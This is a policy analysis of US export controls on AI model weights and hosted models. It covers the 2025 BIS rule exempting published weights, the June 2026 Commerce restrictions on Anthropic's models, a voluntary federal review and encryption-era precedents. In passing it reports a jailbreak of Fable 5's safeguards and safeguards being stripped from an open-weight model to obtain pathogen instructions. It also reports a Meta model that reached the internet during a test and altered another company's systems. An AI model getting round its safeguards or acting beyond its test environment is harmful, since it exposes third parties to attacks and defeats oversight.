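The background to this judgment was NTIA's July 2024 report, which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA found that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. It focused on "marginal risk", the harm an open release would make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and other existing technology.

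Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on an advanced model without training one themselves, and run it on their own machines. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this because it sells the chips for those machines. But Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, also opposed blanket bans on open weights that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

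Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* is more skeptical. It counts at least 100,000 models built on Meta's Llama and notes that outside audits can make models safer, but finds it less clear that open models drive progress at the frontier. It also suggests a political reason for the exclusion. Supporters of open models had just fought fiercely against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that covered those models, and federal officials had good reason to expect the same opposition.

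The open release of encryption mainly harmed intelligence agencies. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that exports would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. Open release also let everyone else protect their own messages and let cryptographers test each other's methods. Encryption code mostly defends its user, whereas a model that finds flaws in software can help its user fix or exploit them, so the model's benefits and risks are harder to separate.

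BIS's judgment about weights also depended on how open models compared with closed ones at the time. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) notes that closed models had historically been more advanced. Epoch AI had estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. A dangerous new ability would probably appear first in a closed model. Governments and companies could then use the year to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws found using the closed model.

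By late 2026, closed models had a much shorter lead over open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, with the best publicly available closed models. On December 3, Kimi was about three months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Epoch's figure is probably the better guide to risk, since hacking is one of the clearest ways for a model to do harm. Raschka's figure also leaves out closed models that companies have not released. Closed models are still ahead, as BIS assumed, but by roughly half as much as in 2024 on one measure and a quarter as much on the other.

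This does not show that the risks now outweigh the benefits, because a better open model is more useful to hospitals as well as to hackers. The added risk of an American release also depends on what other developers have already published. An American model slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little danger, but one that matched the best closed models could give everyone abilities previously available only through companies that can monitor their customers and cut them off.

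BIS made one judgment for all of these cases. Just Security proposes judging each model separately. Developers could then release most models broadly, but might limit access to a model that could help design biological weapons to vetted researchers. This would follow NTIA's idea of marginal risk more closely than a blanket exclusion does.

The word "currently" also had no practical effect in BIS's rule, which set no expiry date for the exclusion and no level of capability at which it would end. If the balance changed, officials would have had to notice and write a new rule. The Trump administration abandoned the rule but at first took the same position on open weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signaled opposition to export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Less than a year later, Uren wrote in *Knives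 Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments had both signaled plans to rein in open-weight models.

### One customer or everyone

While the January 2025 rule was in force, an American company with an unpublished model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license to send the weights to a Brazilian bank in São Paulo, and could have expected a refusal. It would have needed no license to post the weights for anyone to download, including the bank and the Chinese army, even though this was the greater risk.

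*The open weight paradox* reports that several analysts have called this a "paradox" or a "loophole". It compares the policy to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. Encryption controls had a similar problem after January 2000. A company generally needed a license to give its unpublished source code to a foreign government, but could give the code to nearly every government at once by posting it online.

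The best reply is that 4E091 was largely a rule against theft. According to King & Spalding, BIS wanted advanced American weights stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions". Many leading developers do not want to publish their best models, and each copy in a poorly guarded data center gives spies another chance to steal one. Security conditions reduce that risk even if another company chooses to publish. But this only explains why BIS would license private transfers, not why it would exempt publication, since a thief usually takes weights for one government while publication makes them available to every government.

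A second reply is that the number of recipients is a poor measure of danger. If one army secretly gets a powerful model, its rivals may not know about it and cannot study it, whereas publication gives them the model too and lets defenders use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. This argument is good for encryption and reasonable for many models. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, because a single user among millions might be enough to cause the harm.

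Just Security objects that export controls on open models would be porous. A developer would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, and people in a forbidden country could still steal them or get them through an intermediary. This is a strong objection to letting only some countries download a model, but a weaker one to delaying a release altogether, because the public would then have no copies to pass on.

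Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". A chokepoint can prevent a public release only if it comes before publication. Advanced chips are an example, since a company that cannot get enough of them cannot train a frontier model to publish. Most of the January 2025 rule was about chips, so the objection is weaker against the whole rule than against 4E091 alone.

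Chip controls do little, however, about an American company that already has the chips it needs. The last chance to act is after the company finishes training and before it posts the weights, and the exclusion for published weights left that chance unused. Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce their models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not they release the weights. Under such a duty, the company with the 3 × 10^26 model would have to deal with its risks before posting it, and BIS would not have to decide who could download it. If officials could also forbid the posting, the company would have a plausible prior restraint claim, and the protections that Vagle recommends would matter most.

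## Federal action on closed models in 2026 and the position of open weights

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two finished, closed AI models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by writing to the company, without relying on any rule about weights. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. On June 9 it launched Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn.

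Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about both models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The requirement included deemed exports, so it also covered foreign nationals in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees.

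Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one applied to every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented.

### The legal bases and the shutdown

The letter cited two sources of authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute that authorizes the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license for particular exports of any item subject to the EAR if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries,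 including China and Russia.

Neither basis fits a worldwide restriction easily. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the statutory power before. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that, unlike license decisions, "is-informed" letters don't need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

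The military intelligence regulation concerns named countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for extending that concern to every foreign person.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit against the order.

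Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Officials believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the operation of a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

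On June 26 Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organizations at around 100. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

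Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks". The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The lawsuit did not settle whether Commerce had the authority it claimed.

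### Is using a hosted model an export?

People can use a hosted model without receiving its weights. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

The June letter treated this access as an export. Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority, but lawyers have worked out several arguments it could make.

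One argument relies on distillation, in which people put a huge number of questions to a model and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. Commerce could therefore argue that access to a model gives away much of what its weights would. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable replies by comparing models with object code, whose release to a foreign person is not a deemed export even though an engineer can sometimes work back to the source code. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make releasing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it would make giving access to a hosted model one.

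Commerce would do better to focus on the answers models give. Under the EAR, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model gives a user in Moscow detailed instructions for building a controlled device, the provider has plainly sent those instructions abroad, wherever the weights are. A Just Security article on model outputs concludes that frontier models can likely generate information controlled under the EAR and the separate rules on military exports.

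That argument supports restricting particular answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models. The letter did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone build or use. Rozenshtein thinks the legal theory is plausible, but he also thinks Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban by showing that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

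Commerce could also cite the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud services. However, Treasury acts under a different statute, which applies to many kinds of transactions besides exports.

The critics' best evidence is a set of BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the agency's website in June 2026. BIS said in them that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown infers that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill only to remove doubt.

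BIS took a more conventional approach in November 2026, when it tightened controls on chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies. Under those controls, the export is the shipment of the chips, not each customer's later use of them. BIS may still accept the theory behind the June letter, since a rule about chips did not need it.

Under the current text, the critics have the stronger case about ordinary customers. Commerce has a much stronger case about foreign employees who work directly with weights, which Rozenshtein calls the "cleanest fit" for export controls. But a letter limited to those employees would have left Fable 5 online while barring some of the people who could fix it from working with the weights. Congress could settle the question, and a July 31 Congressional Research Service report gave lawmakers several options, according to MeriTalk.

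### What a letter can do about published weights

A company that had already published its weights could not have turned the model off to comply with a letter like the one Anthropic received, because other people would have had copies. The regulations also give BIS no clear way to apply such a letter to published weights.

The table separates what the regulations provide from the questions that lawyers have to answer by inference.

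| Action | What the regulations provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private weights to a customer abroad | This is an export, and a letter can require a license | Whether BIS has good grounds for the letter |
| Letting a foreign employee in the United States study private weights | Releasing technology to a foreign person is a deemed export | Whether the employee's work reveals technology |
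| Letting a foreign customer use a hosted model | No provision on hosted models | Whether access or the answers count as an export |
| Sending someone weights that are already public | Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR | Whether the 2018 statute allows a control outside the EAR |
| Posting private weights for the first time | No provision that makes posting weights an export | Whether the ordinary definition of an export covers it |

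A letter under section 744.22(b) cannot require a license to send someone weights that are already published, however capable the model. That section covers only items subject to the EAR, and Part 734 excludes published technology and software from that category.

Commerce might rely on the 2018 statute instead, since the June letter also cited it. But the statute's interim controls ordinarily work through the EAR, and no court has said that Commerce can use them to get around the exclusion for published material. A private letter would also be ineffective, because it binds only the company that receives it, and thousands of other people might have the same file.

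The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that section 734.7, which defines "published", could even have given Anthropic a "plausible out". Anthropic never released the weights of either model, so the suggestion makes more sense as a response to Commerce's theory. If letting someone use Fable 5 releases the model's technology, then Anthropic had released it to any member of the public who wanted to use the service, much as a publisher releases material to subscribers. But the definition also requires that people be free to pass the material on, and users of a hosted model have no weights to pass on. The argument shows a weakness in Commerce's theory more than it shows that Fable 5 was published.

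### Could a letter stop a company from publishing?

If an American company planned to post a model's weights on Friday and got a letter like Anthropic's on Wednesday, the weights would still be private and therefore subject to the EAR. Without a license, the company could not send them to a contractor in Brazil or upload them to a server in Frankfurt. It would also risk a violation by letting a Canadian engineer in its Ohio office prepare the files. The letter could disrupt the release even if it did not forbid the posting.

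It is less clear whether the company's American staff could upload the weights to a public server in Virginia. The company would know that people abroad would download the file within minutes, and Commerce could call the upload a transmission out of the country. Commerce could also extend its reasoning from June and argue that if answering a foreigner's question exports a model, giving that person the whole model surely does too.

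The company could reply that BXA needed a special definition in 1996 to make posting encryption software an export, which suggests that the ordinary definition doesn't cover posting. It could add that the weights would be public, and so outside the EAR, by the time anyone abroad downloaded them. BIS's older guidance on technology "made public by the transaction in question" supports this.

The company has the better reading of the regulations, but it would take a large risk by acting on it. Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and most companies would probably wait for a court or a license before posting anything. If Commerce openly claimed the power to forbid the release, the company could also raise the prior restraint argument.

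Kessler left the government's view on open weights unclear. In July, when asked whether officials could make the next frontier developer come forward, he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate with the government before release. "Dissemination" could include publishing weights, but BIS had used the tool only against hosted models.

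BIS could remove much of the doubt by changing its rules. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could add the most worrying models to 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List. Every developer would then know which models need a license. But the category covers only items subject to the EAR, so BIS would have to amend Part 734 to reach published weights, as BXA did for encryption software in 1996. It could do so quickly, since its November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication.

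The four House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models had the same hacking ability that worried him in Anthropic's. If they did, his letter removed one source of that ability, and the limit on these letters meant he could not send a similar one to control the others.

### The voluntary review of August 2026

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a less forceful executive order on AI security. It directed agencies to create a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

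The government completed the review framework in early August. It has not published the framework and discussed it with AI companies privately, so what is publicly known comes from reporters and their sources. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the review tests models' cybersecurity capabilities and covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. It is not clear how officials decide which models are state of the art.

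Accounts of the exclusion for open weights also differ. Hess reports that it applies to models from US companies, while Tech Policy Press says it appears to cover Chinese models too. The difference matters little while the review is voluntary, since Moonshot AI is unlikely to submit Kimi K3. It would matter a great deal if Congress required the review for models offered in the United States.

MacCarthy, who wrote the Tech Policy Press article, calls the review "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses has to worry about export controls. Kessler's remark to Congress supports this. The government could use the same threat against a developer of open weights, at least until the developer posts them, so a lack of leverage does not explain why it left open models out.

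The White House has not explained the exclusion. One explanation is that a safety review of open weights would achieve little, because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy gives the example of Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer.

MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. That is true, but fine-tuning a closed model normally happens on the provider's servers, where the provider can watch for abuse and cut off the customer. A developer that releases open weights can't do this for copies on other people's computers.

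Although users can remove the safeguards from open weights, a review can still test what the model is able to do. Officials can measure how well it finds and exploits software flaws with its safeguards switched off, which would show them what users could do with the published version. Such tests would be especially useful before an open release, and a better use of the review than perfecting safeguards that users can remove.

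The exclusion could have odd results, as Meta's plans in August show. During a cybersecurity test, a contractor's mistake had let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the reports are right, releasing the weights would have put the newer model outside the review, even if it was just as likely to cause a similar incident.

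### Support for American open models

The other explanation, which has better support in official statements, is that the government wants American companies to publish more models. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, left the choice between open and closed release to developers but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It said these models could become global standards in business and research, and that the leading ones should be American. A few weeks later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, contrasted this approach with the previous year, when "policymakers in DC were debating a ban on open weight models", according to Export Compliance Daily.

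Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said around the time of the August review that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source", which he wanted people around the world to prefer. Tests before release, even voluntary ones, would have added a burden to the open models he hoped companies would build.

Republican chairs of two House committees took a similar position in a report on November 20, 2026. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, in The Record, they wrote that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs considered this a security risk and recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as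 an alternative.

None of these officials said this was why the review left out open weights, and the House report came more than three months later, from a different branch of government. Lobbying may also have contributed. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. The two were responding to hints from officials that the government might restrict Chinese open models because they were allegedly distilled from American ones.

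Official support is specifically for American open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", a remark that Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats as part of a trade dispute with China. The EAR makes no such distinction, and its licensing rules do not apply to published weights from either country. The EAR also mainly governs what leaves the United States. To keep Chinese models out of American companies, the government would need other powers, such as the contracting rules that the House chairs proposed or restrictions on imported technology.

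## How an exemption could encourage open release

A government that wants more open models could regulate only closed ones. In August 2026 Tech Brew suggested that leaving open weights out of the White House review might encourage open release. That depends on whether a developer would lose more by publishing its weights or by complying with the regulation.

### When an exemption changes the decision

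Suppose a developer has finished training a model. Let C be the model's value to the developer if it stays closed and no control applies, O its value if released openly, and k the expected loss from a control that applies only to closed models. These values include everything the developer cares about, so O covers reputation and outside improvements to the model as well as money. The developer publishes if O is greater than C − k.

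Without the control, the developer would publish if O were greater than C. A developer that already prefers openness therefore publishes with or without the control, and one for which C exceeds O by more than k stays closed in both cases. The exemption changes the decision only if C exceeds O by less than k.

Only costs that publication avoids count toward k. For example, k excludes the cost of a license to send weights to a contractor before release, because the developer would bear that cost whether or not it later published the weights.

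This comparison uses no control as its baseline. One could instead compare the exemption with a control that also covers publication, which can make the effect look much larger. The table shows both comparisons for three imaginary developers, using invented figures. The control costs each developer 5 if that developer stays closed.

| Developer | Closed value | Open value | No control | Control that exempts publication | Control that forbids publication |
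|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 100 | 120 | Publishes | Publishes | Stays closed |
| Social media company | 100 | 97 | Stays closed | Publishes | Stays closed |
| Startup that sells access | 100 | 60 | Stays closed | Stays closed | Stays closed |

The exemption changes only the social media company's decision if the alternative is no control. If the alternative is a ban on publication, it also changes the chip maker's decision, although the chip maker would have published if the government had done nothing.

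The second effect depends on how strictly the control restricts publication. If developers could get a license to publish for the same cost of 5, they would all make the same choices as they would without the control. In practice, a license to publish would probably be harder to get than a license for a private sale, because officials cannot vet unidentified recipients.

From 1996, a programmer needed a license to post encryption code for the whole world, so the January 2000 exemption mainly freed people who already wanted to post. For model weights, the control and the exclusion were introduced together, so the exclusion could encourage publication only to the extent that the new control made keeping weights closed more burdensome.

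### A model that earns 100 a year

The startup in the table earns 100 a year by selling access to its closed model and would earn 60 by releasing it openly. The next table compares three controls on the closed model, again with invented figures. The 18-day figure matches the length of the controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic in June 2026.

| Control | Cost in a year | Closed model earns | Open release earns | Better choice |
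|---|---|---|---|---|
| License requirement for transferring weights | 5 | 95 | 60 | Stay closed |
| 18-day shutdown of all access | About 4.9 | About 95.1 | 60 | Stay closed |
| Lasting ban on all access | 100 | 0 | 60 | Publish |

The startup would rather publish only if a control cost it more than 40 a year, which would take a shutdown of more than 146 days. An 18-day shutdown might also drive customers away, but even if a tenth of them never returned, the total first-year loss would be only about 14.

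A lasting ban is enough if the startup can still publish after it takes effect. Under the June letter, it was uncertain whether a company could, so a cautious one might have to publish before any letter arrived. It would then give up 40 a year to avoid a ban that might never come. On these figures, publishing early makes sense only if the company thinks the chance of a lasting ban is above 40 percent.

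The value of open release might rise above 60, however, if the ban also applied to the startup's American rivals, because foreign customers who had lost access would look for a model they could run themselves.

A cost of 5 is plausible for a company that mainly sells access, because the January 2025 rule put no new restrictions on remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the whole rule, including its controls on chips, to add about 800 submissions, and estimated that an ordinary application took half an hour. These estimates exclude lost sales and the cost of secure storage. A company that earned most of its money by sending private copies of its weights to customers in Brazil and India could have lost far more than 5, unless those customers were willing to use the model remotely.

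### How large the gap is

Closed models earn about six times as much revenue per token as open ones, based on Mozilla figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Open models account for 20 percent of usage, measured in tokens, but only 4 percent of revenue. The ratio probably overstates what a typical developer would lose by publishing, since the most capable models are closed and their developers can charge more, and revenue doesn't include the indirect benefits of openness.

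In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate how developers weigh those indirect benefits. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, later benefits make up the rest, as outsiders adapt an open model and build products with it, and the developer learns from their work and releases a better model that attracts more users.

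If that is right, a brief shutdown should have little effect on a decision based on years of future gains, while a lasting control could matter more. But Jamison and Yu infer those gains by calculating how large they must be to make developers' choices profitable, so their estimate could also reflect other motives for publishing, such as idealism or a wish to avoid regulation.

The gap also tends to be widest for the best models. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major model releases on a 100-point benchmark. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to openly release a model that led the best existing open model by 10 points. This is a correlation, but it makes sense, because customers have little reason to pay for a model if a free one is just as good.

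BIS meant ECCN 4E091 to cover only models more advanced than the best published one, so the control applied mainly to models whose developers had the most to lose by publishing. This weakens the argument that the 2025 rule encouraged openness.

Some of those developers would lose less than others. Habibi found that large technology companies were about 20 percent more likely than other for-profit developers to release a model openly, other things being equal. A company with many products can profit from outside improvements to a model without selling access to it. An exemption is more likely to sway such a company than a startup that depends on selling access.

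Developers sometimes change their minds about open release. RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and published gpt-oss in 2025. Such changes might mean that a developer is close to indifferent, so a small cost could decide the matter, or that its business changed a great deal between models.

### Why waiting has value

A company that keeps its model closed can still publish it later, but publication is irreversible. In Habibi's theoretical model, a company therefore chooses between opening its model permanently and keeping it proprietary for one more period.

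Suppose a control costs the startup 45 a year. Its closed model now earns 55, so under the simple rule it should publish and earn 60. But suppose also that the model will be useful for two years and there is an even chance officials will drop the control after the first year.

If the startup publishes at once, it earns 120 over the two years. If it waits, it earns 55 in the first year. In the second year, it earns 100 if the control is gone; if the control remains, it publishes and earns 60. The second-year average is 80, so waiting earns 135 on average. Publishing at once would be better only if the control cost more than 60 a year, instead of 40.

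Recent experience supports waiting. Commerce abandoned the January 2025 rule before companies had to comply with it, and withdrew its June 2026 controls on Anthropic within three weeks. A company that had published its best model to escape either set of controls would have given up its closed business for very little benefit.

Waiting is less attractive if models become outdated quickly. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if a company holds its model back for a year, few people may still want it.

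A developer may also worry that the exemption will end, since BIS excluded published weights only "for now". In the example, suppose that if officials keep the control, they also ban publication in the second year. In that case the startup would earn 55 instead of 60, which reduces the value of waiting from 135 to 132.5. That is still more than the 120 from publishing at once, so this fear alone would not justify publishing immediately.

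### The choice for encryption developers in 2000

In January 2000, a company with a new encryption program could send one email and post the source code, or submit the program for a technical review and sell it as a retail product. For the review, the rule in the Federal Register required the company to describe all the encryption algorithms and key lengths and explain how it had prevented users from changing the encryption. For a compiled program, the company also had to describe how it protected against attempts to recover the source code. BXA allowed itself 30 days to process a complete request.

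Suppose the program would earn 100 a year as a closed product, half of it from abroad, and 60 as open source. A 30-day delay in foreign sales would cost the company about 4, which it could avoid by applying a month before launch. Upgrades that left the encryption unchanged did not need another review. BXA also wrote that it used reviews to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction".

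Reporting later exports could be more of a burden than the review, at least for a company with as many products as IBM. But neither requirement was a good reason for a company with a profitable program to give away its source code.

Avoiding the review could have been a good reason to publish a small program, because the review took about the same work however little the program earned. Suppose the programmer in Ohio could have made $2,000 by selling her library abroad, but valued giving it away at $1,500. A review that cost her $1,000 in time and legal advice would have made publishing the better choice. The control on weights could not have had this effect on small developers, because they could not afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

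### Publishing one model to free another

The moving threshold in 4E091 depended on how much compute others would need to match the best published model, so a company might have published one model to remove export controls on another. Usually this would have meant giving away a better model to remove controls on a worse one, which makes little commercial sense.

A company with secret training methods could have done better. Suppose its methods need half as much compute as the best published ones. It publishes an older model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which anyone else would need 4 × 10^26 to match. If this is now the most advanced published model, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26. The company's newer model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, no longer needs a license, even though it is better than the one it published.

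The company would have to keep its methods secret when it published the older model. Otherwise others could match that model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold would be too low to exempt the newer one.

Whether this would be profitable depends on the sales of both models. Suppose the older model would earn 10 if it stayed closed and 8 if it were open, and the control reduces the newer model's earnings by 5. Publishing the older model would lose 2 on that model and save 5 on the newer one, so it would be worthwhile as long as the free model took less than 3 from the newer model's sales.

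The allowance for models built on published weights offered another way to do this. A company could publish a basic version of its model, train a private copy further within the limit of 25 percent of the moving threshold, and export the improved copy without a license. Rivals could build on the same published version, so the company would have to do the additional training better than they did.

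Both plans offered too small a reward to be convincing. A company could already sell remote access to its best model in most of the world, so it would gain only an easier way to move the weights. In the first plan, it would have to give away the best open model in existence, which its customers could then use for free. Its rivals' closed models could also benefit from the higher threshold even if those rivals published nothing, so each company would have a reason to wait for someone else to publish.

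### Publishing to reach one customer

Under the 2025 rule, a company that could not get a license to send its weights to a bank in São Paulo could have published them for the bank to download. CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that developers of open models cannot control who has access to them. A developer trying to get around the license requirement would publish its weights for that reason.

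To make money this way, the developer would need to sell the customer something besides the weights, which are now free. In the running example, publishing costs the startup 40 a year, so a contract to install and support the model would have to bring in more than that.

The plan was more practical for encryption, because after January 2000 a company could have posted its source code and charged a foreign ministry for technical help. But the ministry might not have needed this arrangement, since BXA wrote in the Federal Register that it might look favorably on licenses for civil government uses such as social insurance and pensions.

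For AI models, remote access is usually a better solution than publication. The bank can use the closed model without receiving its weights, and the startup keeps its other paying customers. Publication would be more useful for reaching a customer that refused to send its data to an American company, such as a foreign army. But an army is unlikely to reveal that it uses the model by signing a large support contract, so a commercial developer would gain little from publishing.

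A developer that wanted to help a foreign government for political reasons would not need the contract. Published weights are outside the EAR whatever the developer's motive, so the exemption could matter a great deal in that case. That motive would be unusual for an American company that had spent enough to train a leading model.

### Publishing to avoid a review

If the startup held back a finished closed model for the full 30 days of the voluntary federal review, it would lose about 8 of the 100 it could earn in a year. That loss might persuade a developer with a gap of less than 8 to publish, but the startup's gap is 40.

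A developer that dislikes a voluntary review can also decline it and keep its model closed. It has a reason to publish only if it expects something worse after declining, such as a letter like Anthropic's. Even then, another 18-day shutdown would cost the startup only about 5.

The incentive would be much stronger if Congress made the review mandatory and banned models that failed it. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews would need such a ban to have any force, and that the government would also have to find a way to restrict dangerous open models. If Congress exempted open models instead, developers would have the most reason to publish the models most likely to fail the review.

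For example, a developer that saw a 10 percent chance of failing the review could expect to earn 90 by keeping its model closed, so it would accept the review. One that saw a 50 percent chance could expect only 50, so it would publish instead and earn 60. Officials would then mostly test the safer models, and the riskier ones would be published without review.

This assumes that openly releasing a dangerous model is worth as much to its developer as openly releasing a safe one. But a company that published a model it expected to fail the review would risk lawsuits and serious damage to its reputation if someone used the model in an attack. If the developer expected those risks to cost it more than 10 a year, it would be better off going through the review.

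## What developers did under the exemptions

Exempting publication from export controls should change few developers' decisions if a closed product earns much more than an open one. Encryption is a better test of this than AI because the January 2000 rule took effect and lasted, and the projects that used it left public records.

### Mozilla's missing encryption code

In March 1998 Netscape published the source code of its web browser and founded the Mozilla project to develop it. Before publishing, it removed the encryption code, including the code for SSL, the protocol that protected passwords and card numbers sent to websites. A report carried by LWN, a Linux news site, attributed the removal to Netscape's license for algorithms from RSA Data Security. The export rules were a second obstacle because they required a license to post strong encryption. Within days, ten programmers, including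 the Australians Eric Young and Tim Hudson, announced that they would put full-strength encryption back in.

BXA's new rule took effect on January 14, 2000. Four days later, the Sun-Netscape Alliance, the joint venture that sold Netscape's server software, promised to publish the source code for two pieces of security software, according to Mozilla's *Sun-Netscape Alliance To Contribute Source Code for Security Libraries* (2000). Network Security Services (NSS) did the encryption, and Personal Security Manager (PSM) connected it to the browser. The Alliance promised the first code by March 31 and posted it on February 11.

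The posted code still could not encrypt anything by itself. Hecker (2000) explains in *Mozilla Crypto FAQ* that the Alliance left out the algorithms because RSA held a US patent on the main one. Mozilla users who wanted SSL had to install a compiled add-on without public source code. RSA gave up the patent on September 6, two weeks before it was due to expire, and the NSS developers then started on an open version.

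Network Security Services (NSS) is the clearest case of a company opening closed code soon after the rule changed. Mozilla's *History of NSS* traces the code to the first Netscape browser. Netscape later supplied it to selected customers, and the Sun-Netscape Alliance was using it in its commercial servers when it published the code. Those servers still needed review by the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), because a closed product required review even if it contained published code. Netscape had already chosen to open the browser's source code in 1998, and the exemption let the Alliance open the security code too. The browser could then include security features, and outside programmers could improve them.

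Export controls had also affected how Netscape designed its software. Around 1998, its engineers planned Personal Security Manager (PSM) as a separate program to handle the browser's encryption. According to Mozilla's *A Brief History of Personal Security Manager*, one of several reasons was that isolating the encryption made it harder for users to get around the limits built into international versions. After the rules changed, the engineers redesigned PSM as an ordinary part of the browser.

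### Debian and the Linux kernel

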